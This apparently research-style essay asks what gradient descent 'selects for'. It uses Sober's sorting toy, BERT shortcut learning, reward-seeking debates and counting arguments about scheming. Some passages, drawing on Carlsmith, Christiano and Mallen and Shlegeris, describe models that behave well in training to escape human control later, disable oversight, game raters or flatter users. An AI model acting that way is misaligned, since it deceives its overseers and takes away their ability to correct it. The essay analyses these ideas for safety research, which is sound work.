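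In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), Sober illustrates this with a toy that contains balls and a stack of disks whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. The big balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red ones stay at the top. This sorts the balls by colour as well as by size, but only size affects which holes a ball can pass through, so a small ball painted red would still fall to the bottom.

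Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that natural selection has no mind, so it can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober replied that selection for a trait is a causal fact, which experimenters can discover as they do other causes. They could muffle the sound of an animal's heartbeat without stopping the blood flow, or stop the blood flow while keeping the sound. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

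Sober's definition applies directly to population-based training, where networks leave copies. It needs some adapting for an ordinary SGD run, because Sober's toy sorts balls that already exist, whereas gradient descent changes a single network. (*From Toys to Games* argues against picturing even natural selection as a filter.) A reasonable adaptation is that training selects for a trait if the trait lowers the loss and the updates strengthen or preserve it for that reason.

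### A network that takes a shortcut

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This often works on ordinary sentences, but it fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first.

If a network learns this shortcut, whether training selected for it depends on what the shortcut is compared with. It gives a lower loss than guessing, so training selected for it over guessing. But if a rule based on grammar would give the same answers on the training data, the loss can't favour the shortcut over that rule. The mistakes on swapped sentences are like the colour of the balls, because they come with the shortcut but did nothing to lower the loss.

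A network with two weights shows what an experiment could reveal. It classifies objects by shape, x₁, and colour, x₂, each of which is either +1 or −1. The correct answer is x₁, and the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose shape and colour always agree in the training data. With squared error, the loss on every example is then

½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Training raises both weights equally until they add up to 1. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Both final networks have zero loss, but if the colours are reversed, the first still gets every shape right and the second gets every shape wrong. Minibatches add no noise here, because all the examples have the same gradient. Training selects for a sum of 1, and the starting weights determine the split between shape and colour.

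Disabling one weight at a time, as geneticists do with genes, shows what the finished network uses. In the first network, the loss rises to 0.245 without the shape weight and to 0.045 without the colour weight, so both help keep the loss low. The network relies more on shape because of where the run started, which this test doesn't show.

A researcher has to change the data to find out whether training *can* select for shape over colour. Suppose the colour is wrong in one example in 50. With a learning rate of 0.1, each full-batch step then shrinks the colour weight by 0.4%, so in the first network it falls from 0.3 to about 0.005 after 1,000 steps. The colour weight in the second network shrinks at the same rate. The starting weights no longer matter much, because the gradient now differs between the two features.

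A real agent behaved similarly. According to a reader's comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this.

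### Reward and the things that accompany it

Training selects for low loss, or for high reward in reinforcement learning, almost by construction, because the updates follow an estimate of the gradient. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects some writers' inference that a capable agent will therefore come to want reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as one that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at it.

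Turner also imagines an agent that is rewarded only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object. Selection for reward is then equally strong selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Sober would object to including red objects, because repainting the goal wouldn't change the reward, but Turner's point still holds for motives. An agent that seeks red objects earns its reward *because* it seeks them, just as other agents earn theirs by seeking the goal or the reward itself. As long as these motives lead to the same actions, rewarding those actions can't select for one motive over the others.

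In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if such thoughts were already guiding the robot's actions.

Paul Christiano replies in the comments on the essay that the motives will stop leading to the same actions. An agent that understands its situation can get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will usually favour the first motive over time. The two motives would get equal reward only if the reward matched task completion perfectly. If, in one episode out of 100, human raters reward work that only looks finished, an agent trying to complete the task misses that reward. This resembles the one example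 in 50 that separated shape from colour. Steve Byrnes answers that an agent may come to want the task itself early on, and that other influences on training, such as regularisation, could outweigh a small difference in reward.

The answer also depends on the training method. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In a later note, Turner limited the essay to methods such as PPO and said that pretrained language models still had to be analysed. These models are an important case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

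Chance matters in this debate mainly through exploration, since training can reward only what the agent happens to try. This is different from minibatch noise, which can be reduced by averaging over more episodes. The averaged gradient is more accurate, but it still contains almost no information about actions the agent hardly ever takes.

### Simplicity and flatness

Writers also say that training selects for simple or flat solutions, and they give more varied reasons for this claim. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, suggests that a model with a simpler algorithm has spare parameters, which it can use to earn more reward. If so, the gradient favours simplicity because simplicity helps increase reward. Noise can also favour simple or flat solutions, for example by driving a network out of regions where the gradients from different examples conflict. Drawing parameters at random can favour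 these solutions too, because more parameter settings produce them.

When noise drives a network out of sharp minima, it selects for flatness in Sober's sense, because flatness lets a network stay in a minimum. It need not select for good generalisation, since rescaling the weights can make a network flatter without changing any of its outputs. If flat networks usually generalise well, their generalisation may be like the colour of the balls in Sober's sorting toy, which goes along with their size but has no effect on which balls pass through.

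### Motives that lead to rewarded behaviour

Carlsmith asks whether training might produce a model that behaves well only to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The model might value gold coins, or it might value reward. Or it might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collect coins because it expects that doing well in training will eventually let it escape human control. Models with these three different goals could all earn the same reward.

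One reason to expect schemers is that there are many possible ones. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas a non-schemer's goal has to be closely tied to the reward. According to the "strict counting argument", SGD will therefore probably select a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, according to which the possibility only deserves substantial weight unless someone has a reason why training would avoid it. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in the area for every Mexican one, but that ratio is weaker evidence of where he ate if we don't know which food he prefers.

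Another argument concerns the path training takes. Suppose a model already understands its situation, but its goal earns less than the maximum reward. SGD might then change the goal to the nearest one that earns the maximum. By "nearest", Carlsmith means roughly the one in the direction of the steepest gradient. Because so many goals motivate scheming, one may be near, such as wanting gold coins over all time instead of only in the current episode.

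He gives two objections to this argument. First, SGD can't jump to a distant goal, however attractive, so each small change along the way would have to increase the reward, and it isn't clear that caring slightly more about the distant future would do so. Second, earlier training will have pushed the model towards something close to the intended goal. If it has learned to collect all round gold objects, learning to collect only coins may be a smaller change than becoming a schemer.

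Carlsmith also roughly estimates whether schemers have an advantage because their goals can be simpler. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts like honesty, a goal based on one such concept takes up at most a millionth of the parameters. A schemer also has to work out that it should behave well for now. If that takes 10 of the 10,000 steps the model can perform in sequence, it uses 0.1% of the model's computing time, a share 1,000 times as large. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps, although parameters and steps aren't directly comparable. He adds that neither may matter much if training doesn't select strongly for small gains in reward.

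These arguments are about what the gradient favours or how many goals are compatible with high reward, and none of them relies on minibatch noise.

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) is more directly causal. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes it as a way to think about which "cognitive patterns" lead to actions in training that give those same patterns influence in deployment, when people use the AI. One kind of pattern aims at reward or influence for its own sake. A second kind, schemers, seeks influence as a means to something else. The post calls a third kind "kludges", which are collections of narrower aims that happened to do well in training, such as flattering the user.

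At their best, all these patterns produce the same behaviour in training. Training then selects for that behaviour, and for having some pattern that produces it, but not for one such pattern over another. In deployment, however, a schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. When patterns earn the same reward, something else must determine which one training produces, and noise is one candidate. The follow-up post says that the model leaves out how AIs might change their motives by reflecting on them, which "might be the dominant cause".

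### The dispute over counting

Belrose and Pope reply to the strict counting argument with a parody. The great majority of functions that fit a training set fail on new data, so by the same reasoning SGD should nearly always produce a network that fails. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The share of fitting functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for their software to calculate, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

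Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any, because its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the outcomes for a die are its six faces, each has a one-in-six chance, but if every orientation in space is an outcome, the die should usually come to rest on an edge or a corner. They make the same objection to the hazy counting argument, since researchers also once felt that there were "lots of ways" to overfit.

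Evan Hubinger and others give the usual reply in the comments, which is to count parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose 20 on-off switches determine what a network does. A simple function that depends on 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it. A complicated function that depends on 15 leaves 5 free, so 32 settings produce it. Counting this way, one can predict that networks will generalise. But 2,000 complicated functions would together have 64,000 settings, nearly twice as many as the simple one. The result therefore depends on how many functions there are of each kind and how complicated they are, and nobody knows these numbers for goals. One critic in the comments asks what the counting still contributes once the weights matter this much.

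Counting also assumes some kind of random draw, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes as "drawing from a space" with many more of one thing than another. In full-batch training, the draw happens when the program picks the starting parameters, and a solution's chances depend on how many starting points lead to it. Minibatch noise could make training more like a draw from all the solutions. If SGD reached the Gibbs distribution, its chance of being in a group of solutions with equal loss would be proportional to the group's volume. But real noise isn't equally strong everywhere, and training may stop long before reaching any such distribution.

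The parody is convincing against unweighted counting, but its evidence is mostly about new data that resembles the training data. Motives matter because they could lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where good test scores are less reassuring. Belrose and Pope cite work by Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted test performance well even on data that looked fairly different. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models are a counterexample, because they scored nearly the same on ordinary sentences and those scores were a poor guide to how they scored on swapped ones.

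The coin-collecting agent is limited evidence too. A few episodes with the coin elsewhere were enough to correct an agent that ran to the right. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, as one of the replies points out, so training on those episodes wouldn't select against its goal.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument only removes one reason for a high estimate, so their low one has to rest on their other arguments, which they give briefly. They say, for example, that networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

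Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are definite things inside a network, and they too cite Fodor. He argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since in the wild the dots are usually flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise goal, and that talk of goals is a way of describing patterns of behaviour. Sober's answer is compatible with this, because it concerns what was selected for rather than what the frog aims at. There was selection for catching flies because catching flies fed the frog's ancestors and catching inedible dots would not have.

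### Gradient, noise or chance

If a trained network has some trait, there are at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different about repeated training:

| Explanation | What repeated training should show |
|---|---|
| The gradient favours the trait | Full-batch runs from many starting points develop it, but stop doing so if new data make it useless for lowering the loss |
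| Noise favours it among solutions of equal loss | Minibatch runs develop it more often than full-batch runs from the same starting points, and the strength of the noise affects how often |
| Chance settles it | Some runs develop it and others don't, and changing the strength of the noise doesn't change how often |

The shape-and-colour network fits the first row once one example in 50 separates the two features. The earlier pair of examples whose average loss is the same at every θ fits the second row. The ridge with equal numbers of starts on each side fits the third.

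The explanations can also combine. The gradient may favour the network learning some rule that fits the data, while chance determines which one. So it helps to state the alternative, as in "this rule rather than that one", before asking what training selected for.

### Retraining with new seeds

Retraining a network with several new seeds can't separate the effects of the gradient from those of minibatch noise. People using this test would count a trait as selected for if it appears in every run, and as an accident if it appears in only some. The test resembles Grimmer's test of whether a trait needs drift to evolve, but it varies the noise without removing it. If the noise reliably produces a trait, every run will have it, and anyone relying on the test would wrongly attribute the trait to the gradient.

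A trait may also appear in every run because of something the runs share. If every run of the shape-and-colour network starts at (0.3, −0.1), every run will rely more on shape, whatever the order of the data. Architecture can have the same effect. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 100 runs of each of six types of network, on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in nearly every run, while others varied considerably from run to run.

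The number of runs also matters. If a behaviour develops in 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs will show it. If all ten runs share a trait, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to a quarter of all runs lacking it. If 100 out of 100 runs share the trait, that limit falls to about 3%.

McCoy and colleagues had 100 runs, and their results include both kinds of trait. On the ordinary test, where their scores were nearly equal, pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average, and all 100 were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 questions. Then came sentence pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on these:

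| Difference between the sentences | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" misread | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive read as active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All 100 models failed on passives. They judged, for example, that "the senators were helped by the managers" implies "the senators helped the managers". The models shared pretrained weights, architecture and training sentences, any of which could be responsible, so the fact that every run made this error doesn't show that training selected for it. The error may have been a side effect of a rule that was useful on other sentences.

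The models' scores on swapped sentences varied widely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many "equally attractive" minima, so the starting weights and the data order determine, essentially arbitrarily, which one a model reaches. Their results support the claim that the outcome is arbitrary better than the claim that the minima are equally attractive. The average score was 19%, so most of the models must have scored below 50%, which means poor performance was more common than good performance. The experiment doesn't show whether the gradient, the noise or the pretrained weights made it more common.

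The models seem to differ in the rules they learned, not just in accuracy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that grouping them by their scores on such sentences gives essentially the same result as grouping them by the loss barriers that Juneja and colleagues found.

### Variation that matters and variation that doesn't

A trait can matter even if it varies between runs. Jordan estimates that runs of the larger version of BERT differed in real quality about ten times as much as runs of the smaller one. Some of what varied between the larger model's runs would therefore help explain why the better ones worked.

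Variation between seeds also doesn't show which random choice caused it. McCoy and colleagues changed the data order and the starting weights together, as the PolyPythias runs did, but Dodge and colleagues varied them separately.

Even an experiment that varies the starting point and the data order separately may not show how much each contributes to a trait. Suppose there are two starting points, A and B, and two data orders, 1 and 2, and the trait develops only in the combinations A1 and B2. Changing either factor alone always changes the result, yet no starting point or order makes the trait more likely on average. Summers and Dinneen's results look somewhat like this, since varying all the sources of randomness at once produced hardly more disagreement than varying one.

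With motives, it is also hard to know whether two training runs differ at all. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods for describing a model's persona don't look for evidence that could separate competing motives. A model might do better on safety tests after training while its motives stay the same. Repeating the training 100 times wouldn't help if the tests can't distinguish a schemer from a model with the motives its trainers intended.

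The BERT models are easier to study, because swapped sentences distinguish the competing rules. A researcher could fine-tune many copies from the same starting weights, some with minibatches and some with full batches tuned to reach the same training loss, and compare the share of each group that learns to use word order. A reliable difference would mean that noise favoured one rule over the other. If the shares were the same, noise would at most have determined which runs learned to use word order.
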